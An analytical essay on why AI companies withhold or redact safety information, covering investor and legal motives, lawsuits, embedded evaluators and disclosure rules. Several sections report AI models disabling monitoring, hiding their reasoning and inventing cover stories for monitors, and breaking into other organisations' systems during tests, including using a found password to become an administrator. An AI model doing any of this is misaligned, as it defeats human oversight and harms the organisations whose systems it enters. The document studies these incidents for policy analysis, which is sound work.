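OpenAI could also have had a legal motive for not describing the training data. The Verge asked Sutskever whether he could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material, and he didn't reply. The New York Times sued OpenAI that December for using its articles as training data. The same omission may have protected OpenAI from competitors and copyright claims, and may also have slowed careless developers who wanted to copy the model. Sutskever's ranking is useful because outsiders could not have worked it out from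 the report.

In January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk that as the company got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He argued partly that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. But he also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied in agreement.

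OpenAI's openness was partly self-interested too. The new laboratory publicly promised to share its research while its leaders were already discussing when to share less. OpenAI published the email only in March 2024, to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk. That is a reason to read it with some care, because a company in that position will release the old emails that help its case.

### What Anthropic told investors

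A company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a few sentences that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published the prospectus on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November, and its shares were trading by late November.

The amended version gave investors some reason to worry about delays. Anthropic had earned $16.95 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But its growth had slowed and it had returned to an operating loss, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Executives with those results would rather not also tell investors that the next model might be too dangerous to sell.

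Securities law discourages silence about risks. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

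The same law gives a company less reason to be precise. A prospectus full of things that "could" happen protects the company against the charge of hiding them, while a dated forecast gives shareholders something to sue over if it turns out wrong. American law shields many honest corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in an IPO. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to 12 months. In the prospectus, Anthropic described the same sort of danger without a date, writing that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

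Nolan also reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The range is wide, as you'd expect from someone who is unsure, but uncertainty can't be his reason for leaving out a number elsewhere, since he has one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Other reporters found the same filing startlingly frank. Both reactions are reasonable, because a company can list an enormous risk and still describe it blandly. The understatement Mowshowitz describes is close to what we would expect from the investor motive, since shareholders may prefer a company that worries about safety to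 one that would give up their profits for it.

Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October version. Mowshowitz answered that the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too soon to prepare full accounts to the required standard, and that he expected them in the next amendment. The results appeared a week later.

Investors may also be less easily frightened than executives fear. In September, during a public row over AI safety, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) cited several sources who said the company was still likely to list that year, and it did. Some people even think the warnings helped. Experts and former officials interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggested that both companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they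 needed money. If they're right, pressure from investors could lead companies to warn loudly about AI in general while staying silent about the cost of acting on those warnings.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that the company endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

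That leaves at least 53 incidents that investigators knew about and the public didn't. Some may have been trivial, OpenAI may still have been looking into others, and another organisation may have asked OpenAI not to name it. The court has not yet ruled on any of this. But publishing the total wouldn't help anyone cause an incident, so fear of helping attackers would not justify leaving it out.

Bonta's office says OpenAI also withheld information from investigators. In the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), his lawyers say they received blog posts, "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. It also said that it had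 engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem.

California's suit against OpenAI could easily lead companies to publish less. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's complaint used two of the company's own findings against it. In October, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another company who read the complaint might tell the safety team to write fewer reports, or to share its worst results by phone.

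Yet Bonta is also suing over deception, and publishing the other incidents would have left OpenAI less exposed to that charge. Florida's attorney general had already accused the company in June of "concealing serious risks" and "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

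What companies learn from the case will depend partly on what the court punishes. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a judge counted each of the 53 undisclosed incidents once for each of the two defendants, the total would be $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Some other ways of counting violations would produce far larger sums. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. A ruling that penalised OpenAI for the undisclosed incidents would encourage disclosure, while one that relied mainly on its published research would discourage it.

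### Trouble with the government

Speaking up can also be politically damaging. ABC News reported that President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and that his adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to Nolan. The dispute was about military use of the models, so it doesn't prove that the government punishes companies for warning of catastrophe. But it does show other executives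 that arguing with the administration can hurt a company.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relays an Axios report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Amodei's warnings grew more alarming after February, which is hard to explain if political caution was keeping him quiet. Fear of backlash may be more likely to silence companies that nobody expects to speak up, but a company that says nothing for this reason leaves little evidence of it.

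Companies can also gain politically from warnings, since Congress might write rules that suit whoever helped draft them, and the autumn of 2026 was an election season. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that talk of unproven future threats is more comfortable for the industry than talk of data centers, hacking incidents, surveillance or war. On her account, an executive can warn loudly about extinction because it lets him say less about the present. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't fit Anthropic well, since the company spent much of the year in court over surveillance and weapons.

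### What employees know

If leaders publicly understate what their companies believe, employees should be able to tell. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter signed by current and former AI company employees, said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The signers didn't trust all of the companies to share this information voluntarily, and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone but their employers. The letter accepted that companies should be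 able to protect trade secrets. It didn't disclose any of the non-public information, so readers couldn't judge whether that information was alarming.

Vox had reported a few weeks earlier that OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take away shares departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by this, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Concern about attackers can't explain the clause, because it banned even criticism with no technical content, and a separate duty of confidentiality already covered the company's secrets.

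Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Press accounts of what he said differ. According to the headline of *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026), he said that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. The Associated Press reported more cautiously that he warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over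 AI Extinction Risk*).

Coxon gave a judgement about risk, more bluntly than his employer usually did. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he revealed a secret test or an accident. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that leaving a company makes it easier to speak freely, but that the longer someone has worked on something he calls dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether he is speaking from principle or from a wish to be forgiven. The leaders soon said something similar to Coxon. Amodei published an essay that weekend arguing for a slowdown, although the limits he proposed depended on the whole industry agreeing to them.

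Axios reported a wider gap in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be safely released. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or made up cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

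An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies Axios quoted, neither spokesperson disputed what the employees had said about the models.

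The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so "many" could mean a small fraction of the staff. The leaders had also been making worried statements, but the employees added that particular models already existed and had already been hard to control. Nearly every motive in the table would lead a company to keep that to itself. Rivals and California's lawyers would want to know how good the models are, and investors might ask when to expect a product. The employees also disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed, so an executive may honestly not know yet what to tell people.

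### Companies that publish bad news

AI companies have published quite a lot that embarrassed them, so these motives don't always determine what they disclose. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to avoid oversight.

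Legal pressure probably helped. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing security problems as something that might happen when it allegedly knew that one already had. That ruling gives a company that warns investors about break-ins good reason to mention any it has had. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced that summer that their models had broken out of their tests.

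Some of these disclosures are better evidence of candour than others. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face break-in for long, because Hugging Face knew about it. A story about a model clever enough to hack another company may also impress customers. OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could switch off its monitoring is stronger evidence, because outsiders were unlikely to discover this themselves and it would hardly impress customers.

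Anthropic made a similar admission to investors about its own safety research, saying that its models increasingly carry out that research and that a misaligned model could undermine it. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline", as Nolan quotes it. A company that loses the ability to measure a danger will have less to tell the public about it, even if its leaders want to be open.

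## Who sees what the public is not shown?

A company with a good reason to keep something from the public can still show it to selected outsiders. In 2023, Amodei gave senators a general account of the biology findings and offered them a fuller private briefing. Under tiered disclosure, everyone gets the risk judgement and the main test results, while regulators, outside evaluators or vetted researchers (like those who can apply for Microsoft's DNA-screening data) also get the supporting evidence.

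Tiered disclosure of AI risks is safe only if what the public is told matches the confidential details, and the people who see those details can intervene if it doesn't. Bridges are similar in that drivers see only a sign with the weight limit, while the highway authority keeps the drawings and can close the bridge if the sign is wrong.

### One estimate in three versions

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research into better AI. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped this work up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

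Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

We know this because METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read the private version too. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

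The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic left out how close its estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Neither detail would have helped an attacker, and it is hard to see what a competitor would have gained from the words "plausibly more".

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing staff about fifteen times and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was measuring the whole acceleration, and guessed that AI caused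 perhaps 80% of it, so its estimate isn't of quite the same quantity Anthropic had reported in August.

Outsiders can dispute part of this estimate. It draws on an index of benchmark scores, which METR found had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

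METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The public therefore got METR's judgement, but mostly the less informative part of its evidence.

Anthropic said it withheld the missing material because it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers", a reason unrelated to terrorists or panic. A company protecting its lead over competitors would remove the same passages as a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to slow down, which Amodei says he wants.

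### What the law lets a company remove

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

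A developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version. The statute doesn't require a hash commitment, which would let outsiders confirm that nobody had altered the stored copy.

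SB 53's grounds for redaction are fairly broad, but they don't allow a company to black out a sentence because it might frighten the public or investors. The company would have to state and argue that the sentence was a trade secret or a danger to public safety.

In 2026, New York lawmakers rewrote the state's RAISE Act so that it closely follows California's rule. It doesn't bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

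The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter give their full safety frameworks and risk reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
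|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What a company may keep from the public | Trade secrets, or details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Details that would weaken its safeguards, or sensitive commercial information |
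| Must it explain each redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason allows | Much the same | No comparable public duty |
| What the authorities receive | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Full frameworks and risk reports, unless national security law forbids it |

No regulator or court appears to have publicly challenged a redaction under any of these rules. The closest example is California's complaint that OpenAI gave investigators redacted copies of messages about the Hugging Face break-in, but that dispute is about cooperation with an investigation, not what a company may cut from a published safety report.

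All three sets of rules also have a gap when a company never writes a fact down, because no redaction marks the omission and the company has nothing to justify or store. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover some omissions, but it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The August sentence about "a factor of 2" would probably fall within that exception.

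In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged the wider problem that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy was to give outsiders access.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

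Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The announcement at least says what kind of commercial information it means, unlike the notice at the front of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report.

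*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what METR publishes but can't veto it. This is a change from the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of an earlier risk report. Even then, the company let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records both terms and adds that METR wanted to remove the general veto.

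It isn't clear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. For the November assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which could cover nearly everything in a study of a company's internal data. That project began in August, before the October announcement, so redactions in later reports may be narrower.

METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right at the top of the November report, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that notice, readers might have thought METR based its conclusion mainly on the benchmark index.

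OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In mid-November 2026, it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Delaying a finding can do more damage than redacting it when the finding bears on a decision, though for a software flaw a delay is usually milder. If an assessor discovers in March that a model evades its monitors, and the company releases the model in April, an unredacted report in May arrives too late for anyone who might have objected to the release.

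### When an evaluator judges the redactions

METR has commented publicly on what companies held back in several reviews.

| Review | What was missing from public view | METR's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, 2025 | Passages that Anthropic redacted | Justified on balance and accurately marked |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Five passages | Publishing them would cost Anthropic something and tell the public little |
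| Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 | No specific redactions, but much non-public evidence | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| METR's study of four companies, February to March 2026 | Some non-public information | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| METR's study of Anthropic's progress, November 2026 | Most of the most informative evidence | METR's conclusions depended on it |

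METR (2025) reached the first of these verdicts in a pilot. The most detailed verdict is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covered the danger that a model might quietly undermine the people using it. METR read the unredacted report and asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

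Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR mostly agreed with these labels, except that one of the four redactions covered commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and METR would have described the public safety redaction as protecting "public safety and operational security". METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside.

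These corrections are small, and they suggest that Anthropic labelled its redactions honestly. They also show that little of the missing text had to do with attackers, since four of the five redactions covered business information. A reader who saw five gaps in a report on catastrophic risk might well assume that all five hid dangerous secrets.

METR was most critical of the report that had no redactions. In that report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. METR pointed out that someone who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.

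Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question and had clearly been answering a different one. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR found this mistake because it could ask questions. Readers could not have found it by studying the redactions, because there were none. But METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave particular evidence out of the report, and it said it hadn't examined this for the information it received privately for the sabotage review either. So far, evaluators have judged companies' redactions much more carefully than what companies left out entirely.

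METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But in both spring reviews it relied on the fact, also visible to the public, that people had been using the model for weeks or months without a major incident. Based on the February report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the company. That kind of reassurance isn't available for a model that only the company uses.

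### Models that never leave the company

The employees who spoke to Axios in November were worried about unreleased models, and outsiders know least about those. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state regular summaries, and the EU code asks how companies use models in developing other models. Neither specifies which facts a company must disclose, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

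One proposed list of disclosures covers what a company's models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. A developer would say, for example, whether its models typically run for minutes or for days without a person steering them, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. It would also report scores on a few public benchmarks with each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

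For each item of information, Charnock and colleagues consider what harm disclosure might do and who could safely see the item. Exact figures for computing power might reveal a company's strategy or push its rivals to speed up, so regulators would get the details and the public would get a rough or rescaled figure. A company could tell auditors immediately how an internal model relates to its released ones, and tell the public after a short delay. Companies already publish some of this information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview.

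One of the risks they discuss complicates the usual distinction between misuse and loss of control. Details of a company's safeguards could help an outside attacker, but they could also help a misaligned model that read them evade its monitors. In that case the model is the attacker, and a description of a monitor's blind spots is detail about attack methods. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. It makes sense to keep the exact weaknesses private until somebody fixes them, but the public can still know how long he looked and that he found some.

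Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't remove every objection. Disclosing that models work with little human oversight could bring bad publicity or unwelcome attention from regulators, and sharing the information in confidence addresses only the publicity. They argue that a company is still better off finding such problems early. That may be true over several years, but an executive launching a product next month could easily disagree.

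### A committee to decide what is too dangerous

Most of these arrangements let the company decide what to redact. In July 2026 Keivan Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, proposed taking some of that decision away from companies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out his rules for how researchers should document and check claims about AI safety. He worries that an exception for dangerous information could become "a cover for selective opacity".

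Under his scheme, researchers can publish everything, publish with redactions, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or announce that something exists and release it later. He compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to synthesise the drug.

A committee would decide each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert on the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge was proprietary, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify releasing a model would go to a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

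The committee would have to answer five questions in writing:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
- How plausible is that, and how much harm would it do?
- Would redacting, summarising or limiting access be enough?
- Which level of disclosure applies?
- On what date, or under what condition, will someone reconsider?

A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record what category of material the committee withheld and at which level, when the review was due and which members signed. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, the committee wasn't independent enough or the review date had passed. At least half of the appeal committee's members would have to be new.

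Suppose a company found that its model could help novices with one stage of making a biological weapon. The committee might approve withholding the name of the stage, the test questions and the transcripts, and schedule a review for the following June. From the log, the public would learn that a biological test result existed, that three named people had agreed to restrict part of it, and when the decision would be reviewed, so a journalist would know whom to ask and when. An attacker would learn very little from the log that Amodei hasn't already said in public.

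The review date is probably the most useful part. Software flaws have disclosure deadlines, and even the DNA-screening data has terms for eventual release, but companies seldom give a date when they explain why they redacted a safety report. In the explanation of its November redactions that METR quotes, Anthropic doesn't say when the information will stop being useful to rivals, though the field is moving so fast that some of it might be out of date within a year.

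The proposal has weaknesses too. The committee rules on information hazards, so a company could avoid it by calling a passage a trade secret. The committee would have seen only one of the five redactions in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Naming the members makes them accountable, but it could expose them to harassment or to approaches from people who want the secret. A company that picks its own outside expert can also choose someone who is likely to agree with it.

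Two people who applied Navaie's scoring rules to published papers largely agreed, but that doesn't test whether the committees would work. Navaie also reviewed ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, and he coded it alone. If the pattern holds, companies aren't unusual in asking readers to trust them.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and what can they do?

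Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. This arrangement creates much less of a conflict of interest than ordinary financial auditing, in which a company pays the firm that checks its accounts. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

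But Anthropic chose METR and its other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it decides how much access each one gets. Even if all the evaluators it could choose are honest, a company may prefer the one whose methods find the fewest problems, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to press only some of its objections.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take back.

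Evidence since he wrote this in September partly counters his argument. METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, including that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that most of the best evidence was missing from public view. Friends trying to protect the company would have left those out. He has a good case on staffing, since two and a half people can't watch everything a company of that size does in eleven weeks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

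His objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, and they report to an agency that can order it to change. Anthropic, by contrast, could end its arrangement with METR, though METR can publish. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge isn't a law. Amodei seems to accept this, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development.

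The November report shows how the lack of authority affects the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Yet METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can't tell which of these descriptions should weigh more without seeing the evidence. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret.

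Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Members of Congress could then read the evidence without publishing it and, unlike METR, they could change the law.

Other governments already receive some information, but their power to act on it varies. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine its maker and, in serious cases, restrict the model or order it off the European market. Its authority over models that companies use only internally is less certain, because the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market.

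California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries of risks from internal use. It can pass them to the governor, lawmakers or federal officials, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But if a company discloses in a summary that it is struggling to contain an unreleased model, it has complied with the law as long as it has assessed the risk, followed its own framework and reported honestly. SB 53 then gives officials no power to make it switch the model off.

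## How can an outsider tell restraint from evasion?

Lawmakers can subpoena documents, and embedded evaluators can read some of them. Everyone else has to guess at what a company doesn't publish. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, mostly for companies and their investors, and they first concluded that a company should rarely benefit from staying silent.

### Why silence is hard to read

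Smith explains the argument with student grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can show an employer a genuine transcript or nothing. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, the employer will assume that the others average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now looks worse than they are, so they show their transcripts too. The remaining students then average 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 the same reason to show theirs. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by showing a transcript.

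Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. It requires disclosure to be free and the sender to be able to prove any true claim, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). If AI companies met these conditions, refusing to publish a test result would amount to admitting that it was terrible.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how the argument breaks down. In his version, some managers have no news and can't prove it, so investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). An AI company may likewise have nothing to report because it hasn't run the test. It can also have an innocent reason to withhold a result if publishing it would help an attacker.

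### How many companies would hide?

In an example with invented numbers, danger runs from 0 to 1 and companies are spread evenly along the scale. A share q of them cannot disclose how dangerous they are, whatever their level of danger. The others are free to disclose and want to look as safe as possible. The public knows all this but can't tell which silent companies are unable to disclose and which choose not to.

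A free company will speak if its danger is below some threshold t and keep quiet if it is above. The companies with an honest reason have an average danger of 0.5. The hiding companies lie between t and 1, so they average (1 + t)/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, which means that t equals the average danger of all the silent companies together:

t = [q × 0.5 + (1 − q)(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

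This simplifies to (1 − q)t² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = 1/(1 + √q).

| Companies with an honest reason (q) | Threshold (t) | Free companies that hide | Silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

When honest reasons for silence are rare, fewer of the companies that are free to speak will risk staying silent, but any particular silent company deserves more suspicion. Judging a silence therefore requires knowing roughly how common honest reasons for it are. They are very common for withholding the steps to make a biological weapon, but close to nonexistent for withholding a chief executive's opinion about whether the world is in danger.

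The example also shows why a company that publishes bad news may still be hiding worse. At q = 50%, a company with a danger of 0.9 says nothing, but one at 0.55 speaks up, even though it is more dangerous than average, because people would otherwise assume its danger was 0.59.

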